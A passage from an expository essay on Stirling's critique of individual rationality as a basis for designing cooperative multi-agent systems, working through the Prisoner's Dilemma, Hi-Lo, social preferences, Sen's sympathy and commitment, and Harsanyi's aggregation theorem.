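# Individual rationality and group interests in the design of cooperative artificial societies

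## The argument and the terms it needs

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's outcome depends on what all of them choose. Its standard assumption is individual rationality, which means that each party chooses whatever maximises its own expected utility, given what it expects the others to do. Economists use this assumption to explain and predict how people and firms behave. Engineers and computer scientists also use it to build multi-agent systems, which are groups of programs or robots that act in a shared environment, often on a common task.

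The electrical engineer Wynn Stirling argued in *Games Machines Play* (2002) that individual rationality is an inadequate basis for building artificial societies that have to cooperate, because it can account for a group's interests only by aggregating those of its members. An aggregation is any rule that computes a group's ranking of outcomes from its members' rankings. Stirling proposed replacing individual rationality with satisficing game theory, in which agents look for options that are good enough and may adjust their preferences to those of others.

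This claim is narrower than the familiar complaint that game theory treats everyone as selfish. It concerns the construction of artificial societies and one thing that Stirling thinks the model leaves out. To see what that is and whether it matters, a reader needs a few definitions and two small games.

### Utilities, best replies and equilibrium

In the 2011 conference paper *Conditional Game Theory*, Stirling lists the standard ingredients of a game. A game has two or more agents, or players, $X_1, \dots, X_n$. Each agent $X_i$ has a set of possible actions. An action profile, $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, consists of one action for each agent. Each agent also has a utility $u_i$ that assigns a number $u_i(a)$ to every profile, and it prefers one profile to another if the first has a higher number. A programmer usually supplies an artificial agent's numbers, or the rule that generates them,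 so "prefers" need not imply any feeling.

Agents often have to act without knowing what the others will do. An agent's expected utility for an action is the average of its utilities for the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU_i(a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_{-i})\, u_i(a_i, a_{-i}),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except $X_i$, and $p$ for the probabilities that $X_i$ gives them. The action with the highest expected utility is the agent's best reply to what it expects. When every agent's action is a best reply to the actions the others actually take, the profile is a Nash equilibrium: no agent gains by changing its own choice alone.

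*Satisficing Equilibria* (Stirling, Goodrich and Packard, 2002) uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game in this literature, as its running example. Police hold two suspects apart. The prosecution has only enough evidence to convict both of a lesser crime, so it offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other gets the maximum sentence. If both stay silent, both get short sentences, and if both confess, both get medium sentences. In each cell below, the first number belongs to $X_1$ and the second to $X_2$.

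| Prisoner's Dilemma | $X_2$ stays silent | $X_2$ confesses |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ stays silent | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| $X_1$ confesses | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists usually call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting". Stirling and his coauthors treat the numbers as ranks, with 4 for the best outcome and 1 for the worst, and ranks are enough to show that each prisoner does better by confessing. If $X_2$ stays silent, $X_1$ gets 4 by confessing and 3 by staying silent. If $X_2$ confesses, $X_1$ gets 2 by confessing and 1 by staying silent. Confessing is therefore better for $X_1$ whatever it believes about $X_2$. The result is the same if the numbers are treated as cardinal utilities. If $p$ is the probability that $X_2$ stays silent, silence is worth $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$ to $X_1$ and confession is worth $4p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 2p$, which is one unit more for every value of $p$. The same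 reasoning applies to $X_2$, so both confess and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 by staying silent.

Mutual silence is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. Mutual confession is not. (Stirling and colleagues word the definition slightly differently, in terms of one agent changing its own decision. Read literally, that would make mutual confession Pareto optimal as well, since neither prisoner gains by switching alone. They can't mean this, because they go on to call mutual confession inferior.)

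The other game is Hi-Lo. Two agents each choose High or Low and cannot confer.

| Hi-Lo | $X_2$ chooses High | $X_2$ chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ chooses High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| $X_1$ chooses Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a common-payoff game. Both agents receive the same utility from every outcome, so their interests do not conflict. The best-reply rule alone does not guarantee that they choose High, even though High looks like the obvious choice. If $X_1$ thinks $X_2$ will choose High with probability $p$, then High has an expected utility of $2p$ and Low has an expected utility of $1 - p$, so High is better only if $p$ is above one third. The value of $p$ should depend on what $X_2$ expects of $X_1$, but $X_2$ faces the same problem. Both choosing High is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing Low. In a third equilibrium, each agent picks High at random with probability one third,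 for an average payoff of two thirds. Two agents who each expect Low from the other will both choose Low under the rule and get 1 each. One proposed solution is team reasoning, in which an agent asks what the pair should do and then does its own part.

The two games cause trouble for different reasons. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the individual rule picks out a single outcome, but both agents prefer another. In Hi-Lo, the rule merely fails to exclude the worse equilibrium. Conflicting self-interest might explain the trouble in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it cannot explain the trouble in Hi-Lo, where the agents' interests do not conflict.

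In mechanism design and the study of coalitions, "individual rationality" often names a condition on joining: an agent takes part only if this leaves it no worse off than acting alone. *Coalitional Control for Self-Organizing Agents* (2021) uses a version of this condition, in which agents cooperate only if their share of the coalition's benefit improves on what they could do separately. A coalition that lowers total cost can still fail to meet the condition. Suppose two agents have costs of 5 each alone, and costs of 6 and 3 together. The total falls from 10 to 9, but the agent whose cost rises to 6 will refuse to join unless the other can compensate it. Stirling's argument is about the rule for choosing actions, and "individual rationality" refers only to that rule from here on.

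### What "group interest" can mean

Stirling's claim turns on the phrase "group interests", and people who use the phrase may have at least three different things in mind.

A group's interest may mean the sum of its members' self-interests. If the numbers in the Prisoner's Dilemma measure how well each prisoner fares, they add up to 6 for mutual silence, 4 for mutual confession, and 5 for each of the mixed outcomes. On this reading, the group has an interest in mutual silence because it gives the members the highest total. The sum makes sense only if a unit for one prisoner is worth as much as a unit for the other, which cannot be established from the way each prisoner ranks the outcomes.

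On a broader reading, the group interest is some function of the members' preferences, whatever those preferences are about. Consider two rescue robots, each with a utility equal to the number of survivors that either of them finds. Neither has a self-interest in any ordinary sense, but a designer can still compute a group ranking from their utilities. The economist John Harsanyi did this with a positive weighted sum, $W(a) = \sum_i w_i u_i(a)$. The Pareto principle is a weaker rule, requiring only that the group rank one outcome above another if every member prefers it. In a 1951 passage that Stirling quotes, the economist Kenneth Arrow left the content of preferences just as open. Arrow's individual orders all social states "by whatever standards he deems relevant", which could include concern for other people.

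One may also ascribe a goal to the group itself. In *Socially Rational Models for Autonomous Agents*, Archibald, Stirling and Nokleby (2008) simulate a team of agents that must visit every node of a randomly generated network while all staying in communication with one another. Covering the network is a goal for the team, and a designer can hold the team to it even if no single agent's utility refers to the whole network. Many game theorists distrust this way of talking. The economist Martin Shubik allowed that it may be meaningful to say that a group "chooses" something, but thought it much less likely to be meaningful to say that it "wants" something. In his view, a theorist who treats the two as equivalent falls into an "anthropomorphic trap".

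Engineers do not always keep these meanings separate. *A Game-Theoretic Utility Network for Cooperative Multi-Agent Decisions in Adversarial Environments* (2020), a robotics paper, equates individual rationality with self-interest. It then describes group interest in two ways, although an agent could do either without the other. The first is paying more attention to the needs of other members, and the second, given a few lines later, is reaching an agreement through negotiation that maximises the needs and rewards of the entire group.

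Stirling's phrase "aggregations of individual interests" covers both the sum of self-interests and the broader function of preferences, and he finds both insufficient. He does not want a group mind either. In *A Praxeology for Rational Negotiation* (2001), he and Moon agree that theorists were right to reject the "superplayer", an imaginary extra agent that decides for everyone. Archibald, Stirling and Nokleby go further and rule out any group preference that comes from outside, including a classical social welfare function such as Harsanyi's. The group's ranking has to arise from how members' preferences influence one another. Stirling's later papers also call this process "aggregation", so his 2002 claim is consistent with them only if it uses the word to mean combining rankings that each member settled separately beforehand.

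### The four premises

Stirling and his coauthors spread the argument over about a decade of papers. Put together, it comes to this:

1. Each agent has a utility fixed without regard to what other agents prefer, and it maximises that utility.
2. In such a model, a group interest can only be an aggregate of individual interests.
3. Cooperative societies need group interests of another kind.
4. A model used to build agents dictates their behaviour, so what the model lacks, the society lacks.

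The conclusion is that individual rationality is the wrong model from which to build a cooperative artificial society.

Stirling's first premise describes his target. He calls a utility "categorical" if it gives the agent's benefit from each action profile unconditionally, without regard to the benefit that others get from it. He regards categorical utilities and the maximising rule as suited to each other. An agent whose utility covers only its own interests has nothing else to be rational about. Any other sort of utility would extend an agent's concern too far if the agent is to pursue only its own interests.

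A categorical utility may depend on what others *do*, but not on what they *prefer*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, silence gives $X_1$ a 3 or a 1 depending on what $X_2$ does. If $X_2$'s payoffs were changed so that $X_2$ liked mutual silence best, $X_1$ might expect a different action from $X_2$, but all four of $X_1$'s own payoffs, and so its ranking of the outcomes, would stay the same. Stirling and colleagues distinguish between asking how another agent's actions will affect one's own preferences and asking how that agent's preferences will affect them. They think the question about preferences is more fundamental, and that standard utility theory allows only the question about actions. Stirling's later work addresses the question about preferences with conditional utilities, which rank outcomes differently depending on what another agent is assumed to prefer most.

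Stirling and Moon trace the premise about aggregates back to the economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson, who held that individual interests are fundamental and that social welfare is an aggregation of individual welfares. Harsanyi's weighted sum has this structure. It starts with the group's possible actions, takes each individual's preferences over them, and combines those preferences into a preference for society. Nothing enters the result that was not already in some individual's utility. Stirling finds no exception in cooperative game theory, the branch that studies coalitions, since there too each player joins solely for its own benefit.

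In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prisoners do not base their choices on the total payoff, although anyone can calculate that it is 6 if both stay silent and 4 if both confess. If they chose by the total, they would be playing a different game with different payoffs. Stirling and colleagues make the same point about adding any disposition to coordinate to the utilities.

Stirling does not say that every society needs a richer group interest. In *Community*, Stirling (2003) calls the notion of group interest vacuous in a constant-sum game, where one player's gain is always another's loss. For example, when two players divide a fixed prize of 5, no outcome is better for the pair than any other. At the opposite extreme, all the players agree on what is best, and Archibald and colleagues say that the Pareto principle then easily defines a group preference. They are concerned with the large range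 of societies between these extremes, which they call mixed-motive societies, where agents have reasons both to compete and to coordinate. They write that if an agent in such a society has no interest in others at all, any coordination it achieves would seem to be accidental.

By that classification, Hi-Lo is at the full-agreement extreme, and the group clearly prefers that both players choose High. But the best-reply rule also allows both to choose Low. So something beyond individual rationality may be needed outside mixed-motive cases too, and the need may take two forms. Some societies could have trouble identifying the group's interest, while in others everybody can say what it is but has trouble getting from there to a choice.

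An obvious reply is to write the group's goal into each agent's utility and let the agents maximise as before. Stirling and Moon anticipate this. They grant that an agent can defer to others in this way, but dismiss it as "a device to trick individual rationality" into answers that look unselfish. The premise that cooperative societies need another kind of group interest therefore depends on more than the behaviour a designer wants. It also depends on the rewritten utility being a poor substitute for a real group interest, which needs a separate argument.

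### Analysis and synthesis

The last premise makes this an argument about machines. In *Rationality*, the opening chapter of a book on satisficing games, Stirling (2003) contrasts scientists, who analyse natural phenomena and use models to explain and predict them, with engineers, who synthesise artificial phenomena and use models to characterise how they are meant to behave. Engineering is the younger academic discipline and has adopted many of the methods that science developed for analysis. Stirling worries that it adopted individual rationality along with these methods.

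A wrong model of how people behave leaves their behaviour unchanged, but artificial agents built from the same model will behave as it specifies. Suppose an economist models the traders in a fish market as individual maximisers, each seeking only their own profit, when in fact they hold back stock to help a colleague in trouble. The economist's prediction fails and the traders go on helping. If an engineer writes the same model into a set of trading programs, no program will hold back stock for another, because each is designed only to maximise its own profit.

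Stirling makes this point most clearly in the 2011 paper, where he writes that models in the social sciences are approximations and are not causal, whereas the models engineers use to build artificial agents "do dictate behavior; they create reality". He infers that a designer must put all social relationships explicitly into the model. The 2002 claim already concerns the "synthesis" of artificial social systems, so the idea was present from the start, though less fully explained.

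Marks (2012) draws much the same distinction as Stirling. *Analysis and synthesis* compares how social scientists and computer scientists use multi-agent systems and summarises the difference as explanation against design. This supports Stirling's contrast between the two uses, but not the further inference that whatever the designer leaves out of the model will be missing from the society. A program can dictate every move of every agent without the resulting pattern appearing anywhere in the code.

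### Luce and Raiffa, and Arrow

Stirling presents his argument as developing doubts that leading theorists already had. The doubt he and his coauthors cite most often is from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957), which a retrospective in *This Week's Citation Classic* describes as the basic primer in game theory for at least two decades. Luce and Raiffa remarked that group rationality is not a postulate of the theory and does not appear to follow from individual rationality either. They added that it may be too much to ask that "any sociology be derived from the single ...".

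The Prisoner's Dilemma supports the remark, since two individually rational agents reach an outcome when both would prefer another. But the remark, at least as Stirling quotes it, is only about what follows from individual rationality alone. It leaves open whether someone could keep individual rationality and add further assumptions, such as what the agents' utilities contain or the rules under which they meet. Stirling wants to replace individual rationality in cooperative systems, and he needs his other premises to justify that.

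Arrow raises a different doubt in *Rationality of Self and Others in an Economic System* (1986), where he argues that rationality is not merely a property of the individual. Its force depends on equilibrium, competition and a complete set of markets. When some markets are missing, each decision maker needs a model to predict future prices, which is much harder than optimising at known prices. An agent's beliefs about how rational the others are then become part of its own rationality.

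Stirling reads this passage as marking the limits of where individual rationality applies. It does, but Arrow was concerned with what agents can know and infer about one another, and he does not complain here that group interests are missing. The passage fits Hi-Lo better than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a prisoner can decide to confess without considering the other's reasoning, while a Hi-Lo player has nothing else on which to base a choice.

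## Whether maximising one's own utility means being selfish

Stirling's first premise describes agents that maximise their own utilities, and he and his coauthors usually treat such agents as selfish. In their review of earlier designs for negotiating programs, Stirling and Moon find a common theme that an agent should maximise its own private utility if it can, within the limits that others impose. Their next sentence refers to "exclusive self-interest" as if it were the same thing, but maximising a private utility need not be selfish. Each of the two rescue robots that count survivors maximises a private utility, although nothing in that utility concerns the robot itself.

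Individual rationality, as Stirling describes it, combines ideas about content, ownership and reasoning. Content is what an agent's preferences are about, and it is selfish if the agent cares only about how it fares itself. Ownership means that the agent acts on its own ranking of outcomes, whatever that ranking is about. The agent reasons by best replies, which means it chooses the action that leads to the outcome it ranks highest, given what the other agents do.

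An agent can maximise its own utility without being selfish. *Mutual support in games* (Colman, Körner and colleagues, 2011) describes a man who loves jazz and his wife, who loves classical music. Each is choosing a recording as an anniversary present for the other, knowing that they will listen to it together for many hours. We would expect him to buy classical music and her to buy jazz. Each would be acting on their own preferences and maximising their own utility, but those preferences are altruistic. Conversely, two prisoners who care only about their own sentences could each ask what the pair should do, and stay silent. Their preferences would be selfish, but neither would be reasoning about the best reply to the other's choice.

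*Instrumental Rationality versus Practical* (2016), an essay on the economist Amartya Sen, traces the confusion between maximising one's own utility and being selfish to a step that rational choice theorists often take without reflection. A person's goals are trivially her own, since she is the one choosing, but it does not follow that they are about her.

### What the axioms require

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences an expected utility can represent. They considered preferences over lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. In the form now usual in textbooks, their conditions are these:

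- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes $L$ at least as much as $M$, and $M$ at least as much as $N$, likes $L$ at least as much as $N$.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers $L$ to $M$ and $M$ to $N$, some chance mixture of $L$ and $N$ is exactly as good as $M$.
- Independence: if the agent prefers $L$ to $M$, it still does so after mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

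An agent meets all four conditions exactly when there is a utility $u$ such that it likes $L$ at least as much as $M$ if and only if

$$\sum_o L(o)\,u(o) \ge \sum_o M(o)\,u(o),$$

where $L(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ under lottery $L$. The conditions fix $u$ except for its zero point and its unit.

None of the conditions for rational preference refers to anyone's welfare. A rescue robot meets them if, for example, it regards saving four people for certain as exactly as good as a 40 per cent chance of saving ten and a 60 per cent chance of saving none. A robot that cared only about its own battery would also meet them if it valued hours of charge in the same way. The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives another example in the chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. Peter may prefer being unhealthy to being healthy, and he is irrational in this sense only if he also prefers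 being healthy to being unhealthy.

Gintis (2005) describes a "thin" concept of rationality, which assumes only that preferences are consistent. He thinks experiments in which people care about one another's payoffs support this concept, because they expand what preferences are about without changing the requirement that preferences be consistent.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much depends on what goes into a player's utility. From here on, the numbers in the game stand for dollars instead of ranks. Colman and colleagues list five "social value orientations", each of which turns the players' material payoffs $u_1$ and $u_2$ into a different utility for the player to maximise. The five orientations give the following results for $X_1$.

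| Orientation | $X_1$ maximises | Both silent | Only $X_1$ silent | Only $X_1$ confesses | Both confess | Best choice for $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualistic | $u_1$ | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | Confess |
| Altruistic | $u_2$ | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Stay silent |
| Cooperative | $u_1 + u_2$ | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | Stay silent |
| Competitive | $u_1 - u_2$ | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0 | Confess |
| Equality-seeking | $\min(u_1 - u_2,\ u_2 - u_1)$ | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 | Do what $X_2$ does |

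The agents in every row choose by the same rule, but only the individualistic agent is selfish in the ordinary sense. A competitive agent is arguably worse than selfish, since it would give up money to increase its lead.

### The economists' defence

The game theorist Ken Binmore has defended the standard model against critics for years. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran economic experiments in fifteen small-scale societies and argued that "economic man" had failed and needed replacing. Binmore replied in the commentary *Economic man* that they had caricatured economic theory, and that their results broadly supported an approach to social norms already common among game theorists. In a handbook chapter, Binmore (2015) defends the orthodox account of rationality against the opposite complaints that it assumes too much and that it assumes too little. Stirling's objections resemble both, since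 he thinks the model builds in self-interest and leaves out social relationships.

Binmore treats a payoff as already including everything that matters to the player. If $X_1$ would rather stay silent when $X_2$ does, then 4 for confessing and 3 for silence are the wrong payoffs, and the two suspects are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Kindness gives a player no reason to choose a dominated action, because the payoffs already reflect it.

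The philosopher and economist Don Ross (2006) questions even whether the "individual" has to be a person. In *The economic and evolutionary basis of selves*, he argues that the mathematics of postwar economics does not specify who or what agents are. Anything is an agent while its behaviour fits a small set of consistency axioms, so firms, households and whole countries can qualify. Insects are better prototypes of agents than people are, since a single set of preferences fits an insect's whole life fairly neatly. People reverse their preferences so often that Ross thinks they resemble countries more than insects. He also denies that utility is a material quantity. On his account, a model of people who settle for a good enough material result can always be rewritten as a model of maximisers.

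Ross's view of what counts as an agent answers more of Stirling's premise than the point about selfishness does. For Ross, a person whose preferences change can count as a new agent, so preferences that shift in response to other people's don't undermine the formalism. A team of robots can also count as an agent, with a utility of its own. But calling the team a maximiser does little to help a designer, who still has to work out how each robot should choose so that the team behaves like one.

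The axioms don't require selfish preferences, but economists usually assume them. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) begins by observing that almost all economic models assume people pursue only their material self-interest. *The evolution of fairness norms* (Seabright, 2006) finds the same assumption in Binmore's theory of justice, and argues that relying on purely self-regarding preferences forces Binmore to claim that hunter-gatherers watched one another closely enough to enforce cooperation. Stirling is therefore right that economists habitually assume selfishness, but this is a reason to choose different utilities, not to give up maximising them.

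### Sen's objections

Sen agrees that people need not be egoists, but he thinks economists lose a lot by making the theory neutral. *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) starts from Francis Edgeworth's 1881 claim that self-interest alone moves every economic agent. Edgeworth did not believe this of people in general, but he thought it close enough to the truth in war and trade, where he could not imagine anyone acting for the happiness of all. Sen replies that egoism is not the only alternative to universal benevolence, because families, friends, local communities and classes also have claims on people. These are group interests of a limited kind, and a cooperative agent may well need similar ones.

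Sen then turns to a definition that makes everyone self-interested automatically. If someone chooses $x$ when $y$ is available, the theorist says she has "revealed" a preference for $x$ and assigns it the higher utility. Anyone who chooses consistently is then maximising her own utility, whether she is an egoist or, in Sen's phrase, "a raving altruist". The theory therefore explains her behaviour by preferences that it defines from that same behaviour. Sen concedes that it still has some content, because inconsistent choices would refute it, but inconsistency is hard to establish. Someone who picks an apple today and an orange tomorrow may simply like variety, or her tastes may have changed.

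Economists have had a related worry about their own work. The survey article *social preferences* reports that they long reacted "allergically" to any preference other than material self-interest. It describes this reaction as well founded, because a theorist who may keep adding elements to the utility function can potentially explain everything.

The definition has a further difficulty in games. $X_1$ chooses a row of the table, not an outcome. Even an observer who knew what $X_1$ expected $X_2$ to do could learn from $X_1$'s confession only that $X_1$ prefers 4 to 3, or 2 to 1. The observer could not learn that $X_1$ prefers mutual silence to mutual confession, the preference that makes the game a dilemma, because $X_1$ never gets to choose between those two outcomes.

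Most of this trouble arises for people who want to explain behaviour. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) notes that Sen criticises the narrow theory when it is taken as a realistic description of how people deliberate. He insists that choices are not the only evidence of preferences. If a designer wrote a program's utility into its code, the code is another kind of evidence. That utility existed before the choice and helped to produce it, so using it to explain the choice is not circular.

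Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment is harder for a designer to set aside. If someone acts to stop torture because hearing about it makes her feel ill, she acts from sympathy, and stopping it improves her own welfare too. If hearing about it leaves her no worse off, but she thinks it is wrong and is ready to act against it, her motive is commitment. Commitment may also lead her to choose something she knows will leave her worse off. It separates her choices from her welfare, and Sen thinks much of economic theory depends on treating these as the same.

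Sympathy fits easily into a utility. Suppose each prisoner's utility is its own money plus a fraction $w$ of the other's utility, with $w$ below 1:

$$U_1 = x_1 + wU_2, \qquad U_2 = x_2 + wU_1.$$

Substituting one equation into the other gives $U_1 = (x_1 + wx_2)/(1 - w^2)$, an ordinary number for every outcome. The divisor is the same for every outcome, so it can be ignored when comparing them. If $X_2$ stays silent, $X_1$ compares $3 + 3w$ for silence with $4 + w$ for confession. If $X_2$ confesses, $X_1$ compares $1 + 4w$ for silence with $2 + 2w$ for confession. Either way, silence is better when $w$ is above one half, so two prisoners with that much sympathy stay silent whatever they expect of each other. This helps explain why Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, describes sympathy as less "seditious" towards orthodox theory than commitment.

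A designer can try to imitate commitment by adding a bonus to an agent's utility for keeping its promises. If the prisoners have promised each other silence, $X_1$'s utility could be its money plus 1.5 for keeping the promise. Silence is then worth 4.5 and confessing 4 if $X_2$ is silent, and silence is worth 2.5 and confessing 2 if $X_2$ confesses, so $X_1$ keeps its promise. If the payoff for confessing alone rises from 4 to 10, $X_1$ breaks it. Giving the promise absolute priority over money would prevent this, but it violates the continuity axiom, because any gamble with a slight chance of a broken promise would be worse than a kept promise with a tiny payoff. A very large bonus is enough in most practical cases, although the designer has to know roughly how large the temptations can get.

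Sen goes further in a later paper, *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, arguing that people can follow rules of behaviour that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals already include concern for others. This is an objection to the assumption that agents pursue only their own goals, so making those goals more unselfish does not answer it.

### Prisoners who dislike unequal outcomes

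Fehr and Schmidt changed the content of preferences and left the rest of the standard model in place. They assume that some people dislike unequal outcomes and that everyone is as rational as before. With two players, the utility of player $i$ is

$$U_i(x) = x_i - \alpha_i \max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \beta_i \max(x_i - x_j, 0),$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the players' monetary payoffs. The number $\alpha_i$ measures how much $i$ dislikes being behind, and $\beta_i$ how much it dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind is at least as bad as being ahead, so $\beta_i \le \alpha_i$, and that $0 \le \beta_i < 1$. A player with $\beta_i = 0.5$ who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At $\beta_i = 1$ the player would be prepared to throw a dollar away just to reduce its lead, which they find very implausible. They put no upper limit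 on $\alpha_i$. In games with more players, each compares itself with every other player and ignores inequality among the rest.

If both prisoners have the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes:

| With inequity aversion | $X_2$ stays silent | $X_2$ confesses |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ stays silent | 3, 3 | $1 - 3\alpha,\ 4 - 3\beta$ |
| $X_1$ confesses | $4 - 3\beta,\ 1 - 3\alpha$ | 2, 2 |

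Silence is worth 3 against a silent partner, and confession is worth $4 - 3\beta$. Silence is therefore a best reply if $\beta$ is at least one third, and mutual silence is then a Nash equilibrium. Against a partner who confesses, confession is worth 2 and silence at most 1, whatever $\alpha$ is. Mutual confession is therefore still an equilibrium, and the prisoners then have to choose between equilibria, as Hi-Lo players do.

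In one respect their problem is worse. If $X_1$ thinks $X_2$ will stay silent with probability $p$, silence is the better choice only when

$$p > \frac{1 + 3\alpha}{3(\alpha + \beta)}.$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, the threshold is five sixths. Within Fehr and Schmidt's limits on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, it is always above two thirds, whereas a Hi-Lo player only needs to think there is more than a one-third chance that the other player will choose High. A stronger dislike of being behind raises the threshold because it makes being the only silent prisoner worse.

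The value of $\beta$ that a designer needs also depends on the payoffs. Write $T$ for the payoff to a lone confessor, $R$ for mutual silence and $S$ for the payoff to a lone silent prisoner. Silence is a best reply to silence when $\beta \ge (T - R)/(T - S)$. If $T$ rises from 4 to 10, the minimum $\beta$ rises from one third to seven ninths. An agent with $\beta = 0.5$ answers silence with silence exactly when $2R \ge T + S$, that is, when mutual silence brings the pair at least as much money in total as a lone confession. In the original game, mutual silence gives the prisoners equal payoffs and the largest total, but in other games the largest total may require unequal payoffs.

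An inequity-averse agent does not always serve the group either. With $\alpha = 4$, a player who is behind would give up a dollar to cost the other 1.25 dollars, leaving the pair 2.25 dollars poorer. This spite can be useful if the other player is selfish. Suppose $X_1$ has $\alpha = 1$ and, after seeing what $X_2$ did, can pay to reduce $X_2$'s money by three dollars for each dollar spent. If $X_2$ confesses alone, $X_1$ has 1 and $X_2$ has 4. Spending the dollar leaves $X_1$ with 0 and $X_2$ with 1, which raises $X_1$'s utility from −2 to −1. A selfish $X_2$ who foresees this, and expects $X_1$ to be silent, will stay silent and keep 3. Without the chance to punish, a selfish $X_2$ confesses whatever happens, and an inequity-averse $X_1$ that knows this confesses too. Fehr and Schmidt find the same contrast in larger groups. Under some conditions one selfish player can cause everyone to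 stop contributing to a common good, and under others a few inequity-averse players can give a selfish majority a reason to contribute.

Their formula does not cover every kind of unselfishness. Colman and colleagues report an experiment by Batson and Ahmad (2001) in which people played a Prisoner's Dilemma knowing that the other player had already defected. When the experimenters had led them to feel empathy for that player, 45 per cent cooperated, compared with none in the control group. Altruism can explain this cooperation but inequity aversion cannot. Economists also disagree about how well the formula fits people in general. Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, reply to a critique by Binmore and Avner Shaked that they consider unsubstantiated. Designers of artificial agents need not wait for this dispute to be settled, because they can program these preferences in.

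### Whether a rewritten utility only simulates unselfishness

Stirling and Moon dismiss rewritten utilities as a trick and would not count these agents as truly unselfish. In their view, such an agent has suppressed "its own egoistic preferences" and only simulates altruism.

This is a fair description of some people. Suppose an economist watches a man give money away reluctantly and assigns him a utility that rises with the amount he gives. The economist predicts the man's behaviour correctly but misunderstands him, because the utility leaves out some of his feelings and interests. But if a designer gives a rescue robot only one utility, the number of survivors, the robot has no egoistic preferences to suppress. One may doubt that it cares about survivors in any richer sense, but the same doubt would apply to a robot that follows Stirling's satisficing rules.

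The charge of selfishness is stronger when an agent acts on someone's behalf. Stirling and Moon support their picture of the field by quoting the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm, who says that self-interest naturally prevails in negotiations among independent businesses or individuals. These parties have their interests before anyone writes a program to represent them. If a designer made one firm's buying program give weight to the seller's profit, that would not make the firm generous, and the firm would have reason to complain. But Stirling's argument is about societies built to cooperate, where a single designer is often free to choose every agent's utility.

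Stirling has a better case if concern for others means concern for what they want. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, $X_1$'s utility depends on $X_2$'s money, not on $X_2$'s preferences. Even if $X_2$ would gladly let $X_1$ have the larger share, the lead still lowers $X_1$'s utility. In Stirling's terms, the utility is unselfish but categorical. However, an agent can also maximise a utility that takes account of another's preferences. In the equations for sympathy, $X_1$'s utility changes whenever $X_2$'s does, and $X_1$ can still maximise it, although the designer has to know both utilities to solve the equations.

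Changing what agents care about helps much less in Hi-Lo. The two players always receive equal payoffs, so inequity aversion subtracts nothing, an altruist has the same payoffs as an egoist, and adding the two players' payoffs only doubles every number. Both choosing Low is therefore still an equilibrium. A designer who can choose any utility function could reward each agent for choosing High regardless of what the other does, and both would then choose it. But the designer would have to know in advance that High is the better option, and the agents' utilities would no longer measure how good the outcome is for them.

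## Whether a group interest must be an aggregate of individual interests

Stirling's second premise is that when agents maximise fixed utilities of their own, a group interest can only be an aggregate of their individual interests. Individual rationality alone doesn't imply this, because it doesn't specify how anyone should rank outcomes for the group. A designer could rank a robot team's outcomes by how much of a building the team has searched, while each robot maximises its own remaining charge. The premise requires further conditions on the group's ranking. The best known are Harsanyi's, which lead to a sum of the agents' utilities.

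### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) begins from the state of welfare economics at the time. Economists had given up the old idea that social welfare is a sum of measurable and comparable utilities. Bergson had recommended a more general function in its place, whose form each person may choose according to their own ethical or political values. Harsanyi showed that a few conditions on preferences over lotteries bring the sum back:

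- Every member's preferences meet the expected-utility axioms.
- The group's ranking meets them too.
- If every member likes lottery $L$ at least as much as $M$, the group ranks $L$ at least as high as $M$. If some member also prefers $L$, the group ranks $L$ higher.

The last condition is a strong form of the Pareto principle, applied to lotteries before anyone knows their outcomes. If all three conditions hold, there are positive weights $w_i$ such that the group ranks lotteries by the expected value of Harsanyi's weighted sum, $W = \sum_i w_i u_i$.

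Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, note that Harsanyi's original proof was incomplete, but others have since proved the theorem rigorously.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why it holds with a fruit example. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana is assigned utility 1 and a coconut utility 0. On the same scale, an apple has utility $a$ for Ann and a strawberry has utility $s$ for Bob. The group's utility $W$ is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. The problem is to find $W$ when Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

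Compare two lotteries. In one, a fair coin decides whether both get the fruit they like (the apple for Ann, the strawberry for Bob) or both get coconuts. In the other, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like, and the other person gets a coconut. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both lotteries, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry in both. Each is therefore indifferent between them, and by the Pareto condition so is the group. Since the group's ranking also meets the expected-utility axioms, the two lotteries have the same expected group utility:

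$$\tfrac12 W(\text{apple, strawberry}) + \tfrac12 W(\text{coconut, coconut}) = \tfrac12 W(\text{apple, coconut}) + \tfrac12 W(\text{coconut, strawberry}).$$

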